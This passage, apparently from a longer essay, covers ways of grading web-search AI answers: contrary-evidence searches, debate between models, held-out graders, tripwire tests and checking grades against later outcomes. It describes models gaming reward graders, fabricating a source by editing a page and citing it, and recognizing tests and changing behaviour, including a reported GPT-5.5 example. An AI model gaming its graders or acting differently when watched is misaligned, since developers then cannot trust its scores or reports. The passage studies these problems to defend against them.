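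Tracing a claim to its origin fails when someone along the way has removed the attribution. An agent may then find five respectable outlets repeating a story and no sign of the blog where it began. Like a historian, the agent should treat the origin as still unknown rather than assume it is the earliest page it can find. This caution makes some true claims look weaker than they are, because honest journalists also leave out their sources.

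### A separate search for contrary evidence

Valla looked for things that should have existed if Constantine had given away half his empire, such as papal coins and governors. A grader can check a web claim the same way. One of Mistral's better answers about Volnoye pointed out that the Institute for the Study of War, which follows the fighting, didn't list the village among Russia's recent captures.

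The institute would probably have reported a capture, so its silence counts against the claim. The lack of other reports about the bicycle helmet is much weaker evidence, because hardly anyone else would have tested it in frost.

A separate model should do this search, with a reward for finding good evidence against the answer. Finding such evidence would lower the score of the model that wrote the answer, so its own reward would do little to encourage a thorough search. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that asking a chatbot to recheck the evidence and sources usually produces a better second answer. This is an experienced user's impression rather than a measurement, but it is easy to test.

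A search for contrary evidence may find nothing when it is needed most. Morgan Wack, a researcher interviewed by NPR, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A false story may circulate for days before anyone debunks it. Until then, the search can show only that the story lacks confirmation, and the answer should say so.

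### Debate between models

The WebGPT team suggested debate as a remedy for cherry-picked references but didn't test it. One model collects evidence for a claim, another collects evidence against it, and a judge decides between them. If one model cites the single favorable trial of the supplement, its opponent has an incentive to produce the other 19, so the rater no longer has to find them. The method comes from AI research but resembles courtroom argument.

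Debate helps only if the contrary evidence exists and the opponent can find it. It also doesn't fix the judge's weaknesses. Both models learn to persuade the judge, so either can benefit from citing a page that looks official but isn't. If both learned the same misconception from the same training data, both may fail to challenge it. Grading each side's sources separately would give the judge some protection, but it would also give both sides a reason to game those grades.

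### Graders that the model has not trained against

A developer can check a model's answers with a second grader that was not used in training. If the model has found a weakness in the grader used in training, that grader's scores will keep rising while the second grader's scores level off or fall. Police forces similarly require one person to record intelligence and another to evaluate it.

The WebGPT team had a grader of this kind, a second reward model trained on comparisons kept separate from the first one's. Its scores predicted human preferences well when WebGPT wrote several answers and kept the best. The team did not consider it a good predictor after reinforcement learning against a reward model, which is when a developer needs it most. One likely reason is that both reward models had learned from the same contractors, including any mistakes that most of them shared.

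The second grader should therefore differ from the first in more than its data. It might be a professional fact-checker, or a model that can look up publishers with a search tool if the first grader can't. Even this may not work on a model that tries to satisfy whatever grader it expects. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognize a test of reward-seeking and adjust their behavior. In one example, GPT-5.5 decided that a stated conflict between users and the grader was a test, and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer.

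For problems like the Wikipedia edit, the WebGPT paper suggests tripwire tests, which give a model a chance to misbehave and check whether it does. A developer could put a search agent in a closed copy of the web with editable pages, and check whether it ever cites something it wrote itself. If it does, the developer knows that the agent can fake a source, but a clean result is inconclusive, because the agent may be honest, may not have discovered the trick yet, or may have realized that the web was a copy.

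### Checking grades against later outcomes

Samet wanted to train intelligence officers by comparing the probabilities they assigned with what later happened. A developer could test an AI grader the same way, by storing its grades and checking months later how many of the claims were true. Publishers can fake a record or a second source, but an event such as a completed takeover is much harder to fake.

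The check needs a fair number of claims. Suppose claims from A sources are normally right 95 percent of the time, and gaming has lowered this to 85 percent. Among 100 claims, the developer should find about 15 errors instead of 5, which is hard to explain by chance. Among 20 claims, there would be about 3 instead of 1, which could just be bad luck.

The developer should pick the claims before seeing their grades, and should include some that few reputable sources have covered. Otherwise the check will mostly measure how well the grader handles news that is easy to grade. The developer should also keep the outcomes out of the training reward, at least at first, because rewarding them would favor answers that make only safe claims.

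This kind of checking is slow, and someone has to establish what happened, often from the same web where the deceiver publishes. Even for a simple fact, such as whether a village has changed hands, the first reports may all come from one army. For claims like that, the developer needs evidence the publisher couldn't have planted, such as satellite images or an account from a reporter at the scene, and may have to leave the claim out if there is none.
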